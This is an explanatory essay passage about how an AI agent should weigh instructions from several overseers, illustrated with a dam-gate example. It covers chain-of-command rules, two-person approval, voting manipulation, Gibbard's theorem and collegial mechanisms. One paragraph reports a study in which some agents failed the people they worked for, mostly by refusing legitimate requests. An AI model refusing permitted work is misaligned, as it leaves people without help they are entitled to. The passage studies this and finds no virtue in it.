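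OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

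The new version also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. By the same reasoning, an agent that works out a compromise between two users should propose it to them before acting, since neither has chosen it.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should generally give the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build products with Claude), then to users. The order isn't strict, because users have some protections that operators can't remove. When there are several users, the constitution lets an operator tell Claude which of them has authority over what. For example, one user could direct a project's design and another its resources.

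Dividing authority by subject suits the dam better than a single ranking. The engineer could decide how fast the gate may safely move, and the official could decide whether the farms may be flooded. Someone still has to assign the subjects, and a decision about timing may fall under both.

The agent also has to recognize people with no authority over it. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested agents that act for one person while dealing with another, such as a buyer who presses a seller's agent to reveal the lowest acceptable price. Nine of the 13 models failed the person they worked for in less than a fifth of cases, but three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing that person's legitimate requests. The methods Li and Shi tried reduced either leaks or refusals but increased the other.

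### When two people must both agree

Some decisions are serious enough that more than one person should have to approve them. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act applies this idea to high-risk remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares faces on camera with a watch list. An organization may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

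The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to December 2, 2027. It also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This could exempt many of the organizations most likely to use such systems.

Requiring agreement can block an action that averaging would allow. Suppose one officer is 95% sure of a match and another is 45% sure. Their average is 70%, so a rule to act above 60% would allow action. Under the two-person rule, the second officer can prevent it by refusing, however sure the first one is.

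Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both confirm a false match 0.1² = 1% of the time, but at least one rejects a true match 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 matches, of which 100 are true.

| Who must confirm | True matches confirmed | False matches confirmed | Share of confirmations that are right |
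|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two, independent errors | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Two, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |

The last row shows why separate verification matters. Two officers who look at the same blurred picture, and who both know that the software gave the match a 98% confidence score, will often make the same mistake. They may also check less carefully because each relies on the other. If this raised each officer's rate of false confirmations from 10% to 30%, the two together would confirm 9% of false matches even if their errors were independent, barely fewer than the 10% that one careful officer would confirm.

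Requiring agreement makes sense for face recognition because a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, which is usually worse than missing a true match. At the dam, it could be disastrous. If two overseers each independently miss 10% of dangerous storms and both must approve opening the gate, it stays shut in 19% of them. An agent should require agreement only where acting wrongly is clearly worse than failing to act.

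### Why people exaggerate

Someone with a veto can also block a decision for private reasons, and people can skew an average in their own favor. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with a model in which a robot works for several people and doesn't know at first what they want. When the robot works for one person, both want the same result, so that person has good reason to be honest. When it works for several, it tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs while each person cares only about their own, so each may gain by misleading it.

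Suppose the agent asks the overseers how far to open the gate and averages their answers. The hydrologist wants it 20% open, the engineer 30% and the official 70%. If they all answer honestly, the gate opens to 40%. But if the official says 100%, it opens to 50%, which is closer to the 70% he wants.

In general, someone who wants the average of N answers to equal t should answer

N × t − (the sum of the others' answers)

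For the official, this gives 3 × 70 − 50 = 160, so he answers 100%, the maximum. If the others reason the same way, the hydrologist and the engineer both answer 0%, and the gate opens to 33%. The agent can no longer tell from the answers what anyone wanted, or how the hydrologist's preference differs from the engineer's.

In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) derive the same formula for a robot that learns by watching people act. The robot looks for goals that would explain everyone's average behaviour, so a person can shift its conclusions by behaving more extremely than she would alone. They also show that a computer can quickly find the best way to mislead such a robot.

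They also discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from users' messages. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by sending it very extreme ones.

### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

A different rule could remove the reason to exaggerate, but very few rules do. A rule is called straightforward if each person has an answer that is best for them whatever the others say. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if people may have any preferences and the rule doesn't use chance, it is straightforward only if it has at most two possible outcomes or lets one person decide.

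In 1978 he extended the result to rules that use chance. Apart from some technical conditions, a straightforward rule of this type must be a lottery over rules that each either allow only two outcomes or leave the choice to one person.

An agent can therefore still hold a majority vote between two options, or let a randomly chosen overseer decide, as in the lottery that Wojtowicz and colleagues study. But whoever picks the two options has a lot of influence over the result, and the randomly chosen overseer may be the one who knows least.

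The theorem doesn't imply that people will always lie, or even that they could always gain by lying. It also doesn't apply if the agent knows something about the form of people's preferences. Suppose each overseer has one favourite setting for the gate and likes other settings less the further they are from it. The agent can then use the median answer, which is 30% in the example. If the official says 100% instead of 70%, the median doesn't change. He could move it only by answering below 30%, which would make the result worse for him.

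Fickinger and colleagues don't rely on this exception, because preferences in real tasks often have several peaks. For example, the official might like the gate shut or fully open but consider half open the worst choice, since it would flood the farms without saving the town. But for a single setting such as a temperature, a budget or, often, the gate, it is reasonable to assume that each overseer's preferences have one peak. If overseers have agreed to use a formula for such a setting, the median is safer than the average.

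### Making it costly to mislead the agent

Fickinger and colleagues' own solution is for the robot to learn from choices that have consequences for the people who make them. They call this a collegial mechanism. Each person's total payoff is then

β × (payoff from their own choice) + (payoff from the robot's later choice)

where β is how much the first part matters to them. If pretending to prefer another option costs someone at least γ in the first part, and influencing the robot can gain them at most M, then pretending never pays once β is larger than M/γ.

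Suppose a person values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and two other people have voted for the second and the third. If she votes for her favourite, a random draw settles the three-way tie, and her expected value is 0.33. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she gains about 0.07 by voting against her real preference. But if she first has to live with the option she votes for, and β is 1, she loses 0.1 by choosing the second option, which is more than she gains.

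Fickinger and colleagues calculate that when three people vote on three options, a third of possible preferences give someone a reason to mislead if β is 0, and a ninth do if β is 1. The July paper gives a smaller reduction, but these later figures follow from the geometry of the example.

The robot can also discourage people from misleading it by watching them for longer. Suppose someone's best option is worth 1 to her each time and the next best 0.8, and the robot will make one choice after watching her. If it watches more than 50 of her choices, she can't gain by misleading it in more than a tenth of them. She would lose at least 0.2 on each false choice, so with more than five she would lose over 1, the most that the robot's choice could be worth to her.

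This method requires that a misleading choice harm the person who makes it, and there are two obstacles to meeting that requirement at the dam. If the official opens the gate too far while the agent watches, he floods other people's farms. And an overseer who only answers questions loses nothing by giving a misleading answer.

Honest choices also reveal only what people like best. Suppose one overseer values keeping the gate shut at 0.6, opening it partway at 0.4 and opening it fully at 0, and another values the same options at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Opening it partway has the highest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, but neither overseer would ever choose it. Fickinger and colleagues propose letting people choose repeatedly but carrying out each person's choice only the first time they make it, so that they work down from their favourite to their least favourite. That might be acceptable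 for a robot that plays music, but an agent shouldn't learn people's preferences by trying out every option when some could cause a flood.

A milder way for an agent to discourage exaggeration would be to give each overseer a limited number of strong objections, say ten a year. Someone who used one on a minor complaint would have fewer left for the decisions that matter most to them. This wouldn't make every answer honest, and ten may be too few in a bad year.
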